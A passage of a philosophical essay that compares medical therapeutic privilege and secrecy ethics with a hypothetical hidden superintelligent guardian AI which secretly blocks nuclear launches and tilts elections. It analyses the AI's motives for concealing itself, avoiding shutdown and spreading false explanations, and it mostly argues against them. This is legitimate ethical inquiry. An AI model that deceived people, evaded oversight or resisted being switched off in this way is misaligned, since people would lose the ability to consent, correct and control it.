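The real case of *Nishi v Hartwell* (1970) was similar. Doctors planned a scan to look for an aneurysm in a man with chest pain. They did not tell him about a risk of the procedure, because he was already very frightened and had high blood pressure. A reaction to the drugs used in the scan paralysed him, and the Supreme Court of Hawaii accepted the doctors' defence. Cave thinks the same defence would probably fail in England today, since otherwise doctors could withhold alarming facts from anyone with a condition that stress makes worse, and many people have high blood pressure. The imaginary doctor has much better evidence than the doctors in *Nishi*, because she has seen what frightening news does to her own patient.

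### How rarely the defence succeeds

Carr (2023) observes in *The 'therapeutic privilege exception'* that few doctors raise therapeutic privilege as a defence in court and fewer still succeed. Cave found no case in which a court in England and Wales had accepted it. She knew of only two reported Australian cases that raised it, and it succeeded in one of them, *Battersby*. Hadskis counted ten Canadian cases on consent to treatment that mentioned the privilege after 1980. One court denied that it was part of Canadian law, seven found that it did not apply, and two used it to excuse the doctor.

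These figures do not show that doctors rarely withhold information, since patients who never learn that information was withheld cannot sue over it. English doctors also rarely needed the defence for many years, because the ordinary test already let them withhold what their colleagues would not have disclosed.

The two Canadian cases in which the privilege succeeded show how much a loose test can excuse. In *Puranen v Thomson* (1987), a woman about to have a caesarean section told her anaesthetist that general anaesthetics did not work on her. He looked into this and found that her earlier one had been uneventful. There was a 10% chance that her epidural would fail and that she would need a general anaesthetic, which carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of being awake and in pain during the operation. He mentioned neither risk because she was anxious and he did not want to frighten her. The epidural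 failed, and she lay awake in excruciating pain, believing she was dying and unable to tell anyone. The court found that he had no duty to warn her.

In *Hajgato v London Health Association* (1982), surgeons told a nervous woman that a hip operation could cause an infection, but not that the infection could destroy the joint. An infection then destroyed her joint. The court accepted that her anxiety justified describing the risk in general terms.

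Hadskis objects that both courts treated the patient's anxiety as a reason to consider the risk less important, although the two are unrelated. The courts also did not ask how likely the warning was to cause harm, or how much harm it might cause. Most people are nervous before an operation, so if nervousness is enough, doctors could invoke the privilege for almost any surgical patient.

He blames the phrase "unable to cope". The Supreme Court of Canada did not explain what the phrase meant, how likely or severe the harm must be, whether the doctor must try anything else first, or whether the prospect of a refusal counts. In 1981 the Ontario Court of Appeal, claiming to summarise the Supreme Court's decision, wrote that a patient's "apprehension and reluctance" could justify withholding information. The Supreme Court's passage on the privilege had mentioned neither, but later courts copied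 the summary.

This criticism is convincing, and the phrase has another weakness. If a patient is so overwhelmed that she cannot understand the facts, she lacks capacity, and a Canadian doctor must then get consent from her lawful substitute. If she is frightened but understands, she is coping well enough to decide. The privilege therefore covers very few people, apart from those like the heart patient, who can cope with the news mentally but not physically.

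An Ontario court was stricter in *Pittman Estate v Bain* (1994). A family doctor learned that his patient had received HIV-contaminated blood during heart surgery several years earlier, but did not tell him, partly because the patient was depressed. The patient later died of HIV-related pneumonia, and his wife was found to have caught the virus from him. The judge thought the privilege could apply if the news would "undoubtedly" cause further harm, but found that the doctor had not done enough to establish that his patient could not receive it. Hadskis thinks requiring certainty asks too much of a doctor. The case also shows that withholding information can endanger someone other than the patient, a risk that none of the four leading tests covers.

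Besides the threshold from the medical records case, Hadskis proposes three limits. Doctors should use the privilege only as a last resort, after taking any reasonable steps that might make it safe to tell the patient, such as giving her more time or having a mental health professional present. They should disregard the possibility that she will refuse. The privilege should not apply to elective treatment or to procedures that are not meant to treat the patient, including those in research. He accepts that no case might ever meet these conditions, and thinks that would be entirely appropriate.

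There is some legal authority for excluding research from therapeutic privilege. In *Halushka v University of Saskatchewan* (1965), an appeal court held that hiding risks to keep a patient from worrying "can have no application in the field of research". The study in that case had no therapeutic purpose. If the principle extends beyond such studies, a researcher could not use therapeutic privilege to conceal an emergency trial, and the principle would also count against a hidden guardian whose policies are experiments.

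### Does the law need the exception?

Cave wants English courts to disallow therapeutic privilege. She accepts that it can be compatible with autonomy in other jurisdictions where the law requires doctors to disclose whatever an average reasonable patient would want to know, since the privilege then lets a doctor respond to the actual patient. She also accepts that it can be compatible with autonomy where the law has no other way to protect people whom the information would leave unable to decide.

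She argues that neither applies in England and Wales. Since 2015, doctors have had to consider what the particular patient would find significant, and patients may decline to hear about risks. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers people who lack capacity, and the doctrine of necessity covers emergencies. She also worries about how judges would assess a doctor's decision to stay silent. If they ask whether responsible colleagues would have done the same, the exception would restore the old deference to the profession. Other professions do without such an exception; a barrister, for example, must warn a client that he may lose his case even if the news could cause an emotional breakdown.

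The drawback of her alternative is that, without the exception, a doctor may be tempted to decide that a fragile patient lacks capacity, perhaps before telling the patient anything, although the Act's code of practice warns against assessing people's understanding before they have had the information. A patient found to lack capacity loses the whole decision, not just the one fact that the exception would let the doctor withhold. Cave replies that the finding applies only to that decision, that the patient still takes part as far as possible, and that a family can take a dispute to the Court of Protection. Access to the court is an advantage, because a judge could then examine the doctor's reasons before the operation and not only after an injury.

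None of this applies to the heart patient, who is able to decide for himself and has not asked to be spared the details. On this view, his doctor has to tell him, as gently as she can, and accept the danger. That is harsh when the evidence is so strong. But few doctors will ever have evidence like hers, and an exception made for her patient could also be used by doctors who have only noticed that a patient looks nervous.

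### Professional rules

Professional bodies have generally been stricter than the courts. The AMA's Opinion 2.1.3 rejects therapeutic privilege outside emergencies, though it lets doctors delay some disclosures. It also encourages them to find out how much a patient wants to know, preferably before there is any news to give.

An American doctor may therefore have a legal defence for something her profession considers unethical, depending on the state she works in. Only about half the states follow the patient-centred standard of 1972, and Cave notes that not all of those accept the privilege. New York has written the privilege into a statute. Louisiana's Supreme Court held that a doctor who relied on it to withhold a risk covered by the state's consent law could never have valid consent.

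The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, was slightly more permissive in its 2008 guidance, which was in force when Montgomery's case reached the UK Supreme Court. Doctors could withhold information that would cause "serious harm", meaning more than the patient becoming upset or deciding to refuse treatment. In 2016 the Royal College of Surgeons warned its members that the exception presents "significant legal difficulties".

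If the heart patient's doctor had followed the AMA's advice, she would have asked him on the day he arrived, before anyone mentioned strokes, whether he wanted to hear about every rare risk or preferred that she discuss them with his wife. If he had chosen his wife, the doctor could have kept quiet with his permission, without needing the privilege. If he had wanted to hear everything, the doctor would at least have known that her silence went against his wishes.

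## Harm from the truth as a reason for concealment

Therapeutic privilege treats a fact as something that can injure a patient, much as a drug can. A hidden guardian could use the same idea to explain why it hides, by claiming that people would be worse off if they knew about it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The truth would seriously harm the person who heard it.
2. Whoever stays silent can know this beforehand.
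3. Silence would do less harm than telling, even telling in the gentlest way available.
4. Preventing the harm matters more than the hearer's claim to know.

The man whose heart went into a dangerous rhythm when a nurse mentioned strokes gave his doctor direct evidence that frightening news could kill him. Few doctors have such evidence. More often, a doctor expects bad news to devastate a patient because she has seen it devastate someone else, or because she thinks she would be devastated in the patient's place.

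### How doctors changed their minds about cancer

According to CancerNetwork, Oken reported in 1961 that 90% of the doctors who answered a survey at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago preferred not to tell a cancer patient the diagnosis. Novack and colleagues, in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), gave the same questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell the patient.

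The low response rate can't explain the reversal. Even if every doctor who did not reply preferred silence, more than a third of the 699 would still have favoured telling, compared with about a tenth of the respondents in 1961. Some of the change may have been a reasonable response to better treatment and less shame about cancer. But both groups said they based their policies, which were opposite, mainly on clinical experience.

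Neither group could easily learn from experience. A doctor who tells nobody rarely sees how patients cope with the news. He may remember one who found out and then got worse, like the patient CancerNetwork mentions who declined after learning his diagnosis, but that man had cancer and might have declined anyway. A doctor who tells everyone sees many patients cope, but never sees how they would have fared without knowing. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than properly designed studies. Their respondents also said they were less likely than the doctors of 1961 to change their policy or let research sway them.

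Many doctors who disclose the diagnosis still conceal how long the patient is likely to live. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* describes a study in which researchers asked doctors what they would tell a particular dying patient who insisted on an estimate. The doctors would give their best guess in 37% of cases, no precise estimate in 23%, and a deliberately inaccurate estimate, usually much too long, in 40%. Elizabeth Lamont, one of the researchers, said that doctors want to give patients hope. *An Exploratory Study on Information Manipulation by Doctors* cites a 2004–2005 survey of 1,137 American oncologists, of whom 42% always discussed prognosis and 48% did so only when patients asked. According to a 2011 commentary it also cites, doctors in the Middle East and Asia tend to conceal both diagnosis and prognosis to avoid psychological harm.

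### What bad news does to patients

A survey of doctors' preferences can't show whether the truth harms patients. Researchers at a cancer centre in Virginia tested this more directly. They gave people with advanced cancer truthful information about their prognosis and treatment, and measured their hope with a standard questionnaire, the Herth Hope Index. *Giving Honest Information to Patients With Advanced Cancer Maintains Hope* reports that the patients stayed hopeful even when the news was bad.

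This is evidence against the common fear that honesty takes away hope, but the study left out patients whose oncologists were worried about distressing them. Each oncologist excluded an estimated 10% or less of the available patients, and the researchers collected no information about the patients they excluded. Therapeutic privilege exists for such patients, and we don't know whether they would have reacted terribly or coped as well as everyone else. Preserving hope also doesn't rule out other harm, since a patient can stay hopeful and still sleep badly for a month.

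A better test of doctors' foresight would compare their predictions of each patient's reaction with what happened. Even a doctor who did well would worry needlessly about many patients, because serious harm is probably rare. Suppose that hearing a diagnosis would seriously harm 20 in every 1,000 patients, and a doctor predicts correctly nine times out of ten. She would rightly worry about 18 of the 20 but wrongly worry about 98 of the other 980. If she kept the diagnosis from everyone she worried about, she would withhold it from 116 people, 98 of whom would have been all right.

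Some arguments for withholding information are stronger than a general fear of causing distress. Rees argues in *Patient Autonomy and Withholding Information* that doing so can, in rare cases, promote a patient's autonomy, meaning her capacity to choose rationally in line with her values and goals. A woman who is terrified of needles might fix on a tiny risk from an injection and lose sight of the illness she most wants to treat. Leaving out that risk might help her choose as she would if she were calmer, but the doctor would have to be right about both her fear and her goals.

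A doctor also cannot tell a patient everything, and the patient may understand medical words differently. Lipkin's *On Telling Patients the Truth* quotes the physiologist L. J. Henderson, who thought it absurd to speak of telling a patient the whole truth. This is a good reason to leave out technical detail, but a doctor can leave out a great deal and still tell a man that he is dying. Henderson added that people often believe diagnosis and prognosis are more certain than they are. That should also worry a doctor who plans to hide a grim prognosis, because it may be wrong.

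### Buchanan's objection

In *Medical Paternalism* (1978), Allen Buchanan objected that doctors lack the knowledge to judge whether the truth would harm a patient. His definition of paternalism, which *Liability and the Legal Duty to Inform in Research* quotes, includes interfering with someone's "freedom of information" for her own good, so it covers withholding information as well as forcing treatment.

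A doctor is deciding whether to tell a 58-year-old builder that he has about a year to live. She can probably predict that he will be distraught tonight if she tells him. To know that silence would be better for him, she would also have to know how he would feel in three months, and whether he would use the year to hand over his business or make peace with his brother. She would need to know how much those things matter to him compared with a few more months of untroubled sleep, and how he would feel if he discovered that she had known all along. Her training in cancer medicine covers almost none of this. The builder knows far more about it, but she can hardly ask him without revealing that there is something to tell.

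The objection is weaker when the harm is physical and immediate. The heart patient's doctor needed to know whether the news might stop his heart that night, which is a medical question and doesn't require comparing two versions of his life. Ignorance is a much bigger problem when the feared harm is sadness or a loss of purpose over months and years, which is the kind of harm a guardian has to judge if it hides to spare people's feelings.

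### If the judge is a superintelligence

A superintelligence might know the builder better than his wife does. If it could predict how he would spend the year with and without knowing the truth, and which he would consider better, Buchanan's objection would hardly apply in his case.

Humanity's reaction to learning of a guardian is harder to predict than a patient's reaction to a diagnosis. Doctors have told millions of people that they have cancer, but nobody has ever told the world that an AI was secretly looking after it. People would also react to each other's reactions, so a panic in one capital could change what happened elsewhere. The guardian could study smaller shocks and would probably forecast better than any human. But its intelligence alone does not show that its forecast is right, and no one else can check the forecast while the guardian stays hidden.

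Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two kinds of argument in John Stuart Mill's case against interfering with people for their own good. One is utilitarian and, according to Dworkin, can establish only a presumption against interference. An AI guardian with perfect forecasts could rebut that presumption whenever it knew that interfering would do more good than harm. Mill's other argument rests on the value of free choice itself, so even perfect forecasts would not answer it.

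Some rights have both kinds of support. *The Right Not to Know* sets out an argument that patients should control what they learn because professionals may misjudge when to share or withhold information. That reason would weaken as professionals' judgment improved. But the paper also grants that a right to control one's own life may be useful against government overreach. This second reason also applies to a guardian that decides which candidates do well, since it has more power than most governments.

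Even a perfect forecaster would therefore face the complaint that people are entitled to important facts about their own lives. The builder might have had his happiest possible year because nobody told him, but he could still object that his doctor let him spend it planning a house she knew he would never build.

That entitlement may have limits. The philosopher Joel Feinberg opposed laws that override a person's sufficiently voluntary choices to protect her from herself. Arneson challenges this view in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* and moves towards accepting some interference of this kind. Therapeutic privilege also assumes that the claim to know can be overridden when the truth might kill. A guardian with perfect foresight could therefore justify concealing itself, but only by showing that knowing about it would cause very grave harm.

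### Despair

One such harm is despair. People might lose their sense of purpose if they learned that an AI far more capable than they are had been looking after them. A diplomat who gave ten years to a treaty would discover that it held because the guardian had made sure it did. A medical researcher might give up if she thought the guardian already knew the cure. Even if the news drove only one person in 10,000 to suicide, about 800,000 people would die in a world of eight billion.

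This is the kind of reason that therapeutic privilege requires, because the harm would come from learning the truth. The guardian would not be trying to stop anyone from making a choice it disliked.

It is much less clear that people would despair. The cancer patients in Virginia kept their hope after hearing about their disease. Their case differs somewhat, because a dying woman can still believe that her work mattered, and news of a guardian might make her doubt that. But people still enjoy chess although computers play it far better, and many religious believers say that an all-powerful protector gives their lives meaning. The guardian would need strong evidence that its case was different.

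The diplomat would also despair because the guardian had made his work a sham, and not only because there was a guardian. The AMA tells doctors to disclose medical errors to patients. A surgeon who has left a swab inside a patient can't justify keeping quiet by saying that the news would distress the patient, even though it would. Similarly, a guardian has a weak excuse for silence when people would mainly be distressed by what it had done to them.

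If the guardian had intervened only once, to stop a war, the truth might frighten people but would not cast doubt on their life's work. If it guided people continuously, it would have more to confess each year, and by the thirtieth year nearly everyone in public life would have reason to wonder which of their achievements were real. The argument that the truth would cause despair therefore grows stronger the longer the guardian stays silent, but only because the guardian has made the truth harder to bear. It could have avoided most of that harm by telling people before it began guiding them.

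### Resistance

The guardian might also hide because people would resist it. They might pass laws against it, build rival AIs or vote to switch it off, and they would lose the good it could have done. If the guardian prevents wars and famines, this loss could be much larger than any harm from despair.

Therapeutic privilege does not allow a doctor to hide a risk because the patient would refuse the operation. Cave notes that a US presidential commission on medical ethics took the same view in 1982. This limit makes moral sense, since information is useful to a patient largely because it might change her mind. If doctors could withhold any fact that would lead her to refuse, her consent would depend on her not knowing the reasons to refuse. The same would be true of the public's consent if people were told about the guardian only when they were certain to approve.

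The comparison with a refused operation leaves out the risk to bystanders. A patient who refuses surgery mostly endangers herself, whereas governments fighting to capture the guardian might kill people who had no part in the decision. Protecting those people is a serious reason for secrecy, but it applies more to a violent struggle for control than to a lawful vote. It might justify hiding the location of the guardian's computers, but not the guardian's existence, unless there were no safe way to reveal its existence without also revealing the location.

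The guardian would probably have two motives for hiding, to spare people despair and to avoid being refused, and the first is the more respectable one to cite. Two imaginary cases help to separate them. In one, people would be badly shaken by the news but would let the guardian continue. In the other, they would take the news calmly and then vote to shut it down. If the guardian would stay hidden in the second case, it is hiding to avoid being refused, whatever it believes about despair.

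### Silence towards everyone, with no end

The guardian withholds the truth from everyone, even if only some people would despair on learning it. The Virginia oncologists could leave out the patients they worried about and let the researchers tell the rest, but the guardian can't be selective because the news would spread within minutes. It must either expose a fragile minority to the truth or keep billions of sturdier people ignorant. An English judge rejected a similar blanket silence in the case of the hospitals that had kept tissue from dead children.

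The guardian can fairly reply that, unlike those hospitals, it has considered each person individually and still can't tell them separately. But governments face the same problem when they warn the public about an epidemic. The warning will terrify some people, perhaps dangerously, and a decent government helps them while still warning everyone. A superintelligence could offer far better help, perhaps including someone for every person at risk to talk to at any hour. If that cut the number of suicides from 800,000 to a few thousand, the case for silence would be much weaker. Those deaths would still be terrible, and it would be glib to say that everyone else's claim to the truth obviously outweighs them.

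The guardian also hides much more than a doctor does. A patient who has not been told about one risk still knows that she has a doctor, and she can ask questions, get a second opinion or go elsewhere. People who have never heard of the guardian can't do any of this. The heart patient's doctor could conceal the risk of paralysis by not mentioning it, but the guardian could not hide its existence just by saying nothing. If a historian noticed that too many close elections had gone the same way, or an engineer could find no reason why a launch system had failed, the guardian would have to supply a false explanation or steer them away from the question. Buchanan's definition also covers "the deliberate dissemination of misinformation" for someone's own good, and a guardian that hid for decades would have to do a great deal of it.

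Finally, the guardian has set no end to its concealment. The AMA requires a doctor who delays disclosure to monitor the patient and follow "a definite plan", so that the delay does not become permanent. The guardian could plan to tell people once it had trained enough counsellors, or once both sides in a crisis had stood down. But it has no plan to tell them unless it can say what would have to change before they could safely hear the truth.

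Silence that was meant to be permanent can also fail. The parents of the dead children eventually found out, and Cave describes a public outcry after two inquiries. The parents then had to cope with both what the hospitals had done and the fact that the hospitals had hidden it. A guardian might hide far more reliably, but an accidental discovery after thirty years would probably do much more harm than an announcement in the first month.

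### Telling people gradually

The third premise compares silence with the gentlest available way of telling, so the guardian has to consider telling people in stages. The AMA says doctors need not convey everything immediately or all at once, and should adjust the amount to what the patient can take in. A guardian could begin by admitting that it exists and can stop a nuclear launch. Over the following months it could explain what it had done, starting with the events that mattered most, and give the details of particular careers and elections only to those who wanted to know.

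Disclosing the truth in stages would probably do less harm than announcing it all at once, and it would also show how people cope. If the first stage caused more distress than the guardian had predicted, the guardian could slow down and offer more help. If people coped well, it would learn that its fears were exaggerated. A guardian that stays silent never learns this, just as the doctors of 1961 rarely saw how patients coped with the truth.

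Partial disclosure has its own dangers. Once people knew that a guardian existed, they might suspect it of causing every death and lost election, and some might imagine things much worse than the truth. The guardian could also use a slow release to manage resistance, by waiting for approval to rise before each new admission. It could reduce both dangers by publishing a timetable at the start and answering direct questions truthfully, even about facts scheduled for later release.

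The guardian also has to admit its existence early, though it can delay most of the details. If it first spent ten years preparing people with hints and films, nobody could ask about it or object to it during those years.

In some cases, even this might do more harm than silence. Suppose the guardian had excellent evidence that any admission this month, however gentle, would set off a wave of suicides that no amount of help could prevent. It could then have a good reason to wait, as the heart patient's doctor did. But like her, it would have to keep looking for a safe way to tell the truth, and it would have to stop doing things it would later need to disclose.

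## Public rules and secret rules

The heart patient does not know that his operation could paralyse him, but he could find out that doctors sometimes don't tell patients about such risks, because the judgments on therapeutic privilege are public. He could read them, tell his doctor on the first day that he wants to hear everything, or campaign for the courts to abolish the privilege. His doctor hides a fact under a public rule, whereas the guardian also hides the rule, so no one can look up the conditions under which it will block a launch or tilt an election.

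Critics could try to change the 1996 rule because it was public. The FDA gave the public 45 days to comment on its draft. Opponents complained that people who objected to research without consent would have no way to opt out. Some commenters suggested bracelets that record a refusal, and the FDA urged researchers and review boards to make refusing as easy as they could. About a decade later, researchers running a cardiac arrest trial offered "NO STUDY" bracelets.

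The Indian Health Service, a federal agency that provides care to Native Americans, distinguished between a relative who can't be reached because he has no telephone and one who would refuse consent because he distrusts research. It argued that only the first case can justify a waiver. The FDA agreed, and wrote that it would not consider a rule waiving consent "where if consent were requested, it would be refused". An AI guardian that hides because people would refuse its help is bypassing consent for the reason the FDA ruled out.

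Few patients read federal regulations, but a public rule can protect them if someone else reads it. Three ethicists who were not patients in the PolyHeme trial could compare its design with the regulation's words "unproven or unsatisfactory" and argue that the hospital stage broke the rule. By contrast, William Spence's policy of never mentioning paralysis was secret. Jerry Canterbury could not have looked it up, and it became known only because he was injured and sued.

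### Arguments for publicity

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant thought that if someone must hide their maxim because revealing it would make everyone oppose their plan, that opposition could only be due to the plan's injustice.

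The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) reads this as a purely negative test, so a principle that passes may still be unjust. The test also applies to the principle rather than to each action. For example, the police can keep the date of a raid on the mafia secret and still publish the principle that they sometimes raid criminals without warning.

Kant did not explain how general the published principle should be. A guardian could safely publish "I do whatever is best for people", which tells people almost nothing, but not its plan to make a particular candidate lose in March. A sensible standard for a rule about acting without consent is that people should be able to recognise what might happen to them and object. The 1996 rule meets this standard because readers learn that researchers may give them an unproven drug while they are unconscious, and under what conditions.

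Another difficulty with Kant's publicity test is that, on his reasoning, a tyrant passes it more easily the stronger he is. Kant argued that rebels have to hide their principle, whereas a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels, because the announcement does not defeat his purpose. A guardian that no one could resist might likewise pass by announcing that it ran the world.

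Needing secrecy is also not clearly a sign of injustice, since the police need it for their raid. The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that the need for secrecy counts against a principle only if people would have morally good reasons to frustrate it. Gangsters who flee a raid have no such reason, but voters who want to choose their own government do.

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) applies a test of publicity to deception. A liar has to ask whether he could justify the lie to reasonable people in general, including those who take the deceived person's point of view, and not just to his own conscience or to friends who think as he does. Bok thought a democracy should accept deceptive practices only if people could debate them openly and agree to them in advance. For example, the police deceive drivers by using unmarked cars, but drivers can know that the police do this and vote to end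 the practice.

John Rawls holds that the basic rules of a society must be public. Everyone should know the rules, and know that everyone else knows them. The rules must not depend on anyone's ignorance, and they should be clear enough to follow and open enough for people to see whether others are complying. One argument for this is that people cannot freely accept a constraint they do not know they are under.

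G. A. Cohen replied that justice can require things nobody can measure. During the Second World War, Britons expected everyone to "do his bit", although no one could say exactly how much that was. This is a good objection to the requirement that people be able to check whether others comply. It does not support the case for the guardian, because the Britons knew what others expected of them.

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, starts from the problem that some policies would fail if they were public, yet citizens cannot judge a policy they know nothing about. His solution, which *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes, is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Under this rule, a government may keep a secret if the decision to keep secrets of that kind is public, so that people can argue about it.

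Necessity alone would be a much weaker test, since officials could declare anything necessary. According to a 2026 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), when governments keep secrets, people cannot hold officials to account for what is hidden, and they lose their part in making the policies that govern them. Telling the public what kind of secret is being kept reduces both problems without removing them.

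American agencies can already refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if admitting its existence would give away the secret. This strong form of secrecy could meet Thompson's condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason to reject the practice as long as people can publicly discuss the permitted grounds for refusal and something checks that agencies keep to them.

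### The defence of secret morality

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who judged acts by how much happiness they produce for everyone, took the opposite view from Kant. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it may be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. He added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret", because most people would misuse it.

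Philosophers call such a view esoteric morality. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's version as "Government House utilitarianism", fit for colonial governors who did not explain themselves to the people they ruled.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 paper, *Secrecy in consequentialism*, which appeared in Polish in 2013 as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*. In one of their examples, a deserter facing life in prison begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trusted people know what he did, so the general gives him work behind the lines, destroys the records and orders everyone to keep quiet. The mercy does good only because it is secret, since if the army learned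 that fathers could desert without punishment, others might follow and the army might lose its ability to fight.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is a surgeon who could let one patient die during a difficult operation and use his organs to save four others. They accept that killing the patient would be right if no one would ever find out and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again. They add that real doctors can't be that certain and have weaknesses, so it is probably better to say, in private as well as in public, that no doctor should ever consider it.

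They accuse Rawls of settling the matter by definition. If morality simply means a public system of rules, no one can ask whether a secret act might be right, although the question plainly makes sense. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it does not answer the political argument about constraints that people do not know they are under. That argument is more relevant to a guardian that governs.

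De Lazari-Radek and Singer also criticize Brad Hooker, who discusses a case much like the guardian's. Suppose a million people can understand only very simple rules, and one genius could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker thinks the genius should follow the simple rules like everyone else, unless this would lead to disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that preventing a disaster may require secrecy. They also point out that Hooker seems willing to count even one person's death as a disaster. If so, his exception covers much of what governments do.

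In his reply, *Publicity in morality*, Hooker traces secret morality to the view that every act, including recommending and blaming, should be judged by its consequences. On that view, the general can be right to show mercy and also to condemn such mercy in public.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer want little secrecy in practice. They think that a shared moral code builds trust, that children can learn only a morality that adults teach openly, and that elites find it easy to justify their own privileges. They take Williams's example of colonial governors seriously, because officials who discuss a policy only with one another tend to conclude that what suits the empire is best for everyone. They also note that many people want honesty from others. On a version of utilitarianism that counts what people want as well as what they feel, deceiving these people makes their lives worse even if they never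 find out.

### Secret rules in the two test cases

The single rescue does fairly well on either side. The guardian could publish the principle "An AI may block a nuclear launch when it knows that the warning is false" and keep its method secret, as the police keep the date of a raid secret. Some governments would try to shut the guardian out of their systems. On Luban's view, this counts against the principle only if their reasons are good. A government that wants to fire on a false warning has no good reason, but one that fears the AI could also block a justified order or launch missiles itself does. The principle would therefore need limits that people could examine.

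The rescue could also meet Thompson's condition. A parliament could pass a law allowing an AI to stop a launch triggered by a false warning and officials to refuse to say whether such an AI exists. People could debate the law and repeal it. The guardian would still be hidden, but it would act under a known rule, much like the heart patient's doctor. As imagined so far, it acts under no such law.

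Sidgwick's side offers a reason to keep even the principle secret. If governments knew that a guardian would catch every false alarm, they might stop maintaining their warning systems, just as news of the general's mercy might encourage other fathers to desert. This danger is real but probably manageable. Hospital electricians could likewise neglect the mains supply because they know there are backup generators, but hospitals don't hide the generators from them.

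Standing guidance could not continue if its principle were published. If people read that an AI secretly decides which candidates do well, many would vote to stop it, with good reason, because they want to choose their own government. A law under which officials would neither confirm nor deny that the AI existed would not solve the problem, because every losing candidate could claim that the AI had caused his defeat, and no one could prove otherwise. The public rule that might make the rescue acceptable would therefore damage elections even in a country that had no guardian.

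De Lazari-Radek and Singer's view gives the guardian's advocate more support. Most of their reasons for openness concern human failings, such as bad forecasts, self-serving judgment and secrets that leak. A superintelligence might have none of these, which would make it much more like the imaginary surgeon than any real one. The wish not to be deceived would still count, but if guidance saved hundreds of millions of lives, that would probably outweigh it under their theory.

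That calculation is only as reliable as whoever makes it, and anyone who feels sure of the answer can adopt a secret rule. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that a person who acts secretly should be willing for others to do the same in similar circumstances. Suppose a second AI, built elsewhere, is equally confident and secretly adopts the same rule, but gives slightly more weight to freedom and slightly less to peace. Each AI might detect that events kept departing from its forecasts and intervene more forcefully to correct them, while the public saw only a series of strange elections. Under a public rule, people could at least decide how many guardians there should be and what each may do.

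Sidgwick's wish to keep the doctrine itself secret makes matters worse. The doctrine's defenders accept that people should publicly condemn secret morality. A guardian that shared their view could watch people debate hidden guardians and ban them by a large majority, sincerely approve of the ban, and carry on as before. Luban calls this kind of thinking "conspiratorial utilitarianism". It leaves people unable to change the rule that governs them, even when they have discussed the right question and reached a clear answer.

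### Two changes of design

A less secretive guardian might keep many of its benefits. A small, independent group could know about it and have the power to stop it, which would restore independent review. In the single rescue, someone on duty could also try to warn the leader, who might believe a known official more readily than an unknown machine.

The group's authority is harder to establish. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* observes that elections work as a check only if citizens have the information they need to judge those in power. Voters who had never heard of the guardian or its overseers could not remove the overseers for supervising it badly. The group's members might also come to resemble the colonial governors, talking only to one another and to a very persuasive AI. Luban warns that leaders are not necessarily wise just because both leaders and wise people are few.

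Legislators could reduce this problem by creating the group openly, before anyone knew whether it would be needed. A law could set out how its members are chosen, how long they serve and when they must stop an AI, while letting them refuse to say whether one exists. People would then know the rule and who applied it. With standing guidance, however, every election would still be under suspicion.

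The other change is to fix a date on which the concealment ends and the guardian publishes a full account of what it did and why. John Stuart Mill valued publicity partly because it makes people decide, before they act, what they will say if someone calls them to account. A guardian that had to publish its reasons would need to prepare a defence of each election it tilted. That would discourage it from acting on reasons it could not defend, if it cared how it was judged and could not alter the record.

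The convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 also deliberated in secret for a limited time. James Madison thought secrecy helped, because members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to their first opinions. But people knew the convention was meeting, and its draft had no force until the states had debated and ratified it. The guardian would give its account after its policies had taken effect.

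The table gives the medical conditions that each change would restore.

| Condition | A small group that can stop the guardian | A fixed end date and full account |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review and monitoring | Restored in purpose, if the group is truly independent | Not restored, because others can check only afterwards |
| An attempt to reach a representative in time | Restored in purpose for a rescue, if the group has public authority | Not restored |
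| Community consultation and disclosure of plans | Not restored | Not restored |
| Disclosure of results | Not restored | Restored |
| Notice at the earliest feasible moment | Not restored | Restored for a rescue if the date is very close, but not for decades of guidance |
| Freedom to leave | Not restored, since only the group can stop it | Restored in purpose from the end date, if people can then switch it off |
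| Review of the decision to withhold the truth | Restored in purpose | Not restored |
| A definite plan to end the silence | Not restored | Restored |

The two changes work better together. The group could make sure the announcement happened on time, and the announcement would let the public judge the group. A rescue with both would come much closer to the medical exceptions, especially if the announcement came within days. Neither change lets people consider the rule before the guardian acts on it. Someone would have to publish the rule first, as the FDA did with its draft.

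### What AI developers' rules say

Two AI companies have published rules of conduct for their models. In its constitution for Claude, written largely by Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic asks the model to be "broadly safe" and "broadly ethical", which includes being honest. Safety comes first, as Fortune (2026) reported in January, and it means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of the constitution, explains that Claude must not actively undermine people with proper authority who act as a check on it, such as by telling it to stop, but that this does not require blind obedience.

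Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), models follow a chain of command and, by default, should not mislead users. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

A hidden guardian would break both sets of rules. It would act for humanity's good on its own initiative, deceive people to stay hidden, and leave nobody able to tell it to stop. Even a single rescue would break OpenAI's rule if no one had authorised it. If a small group were in charge of it, the guardian might satisfy the demand for oversight, but it would still deceive everyone else.

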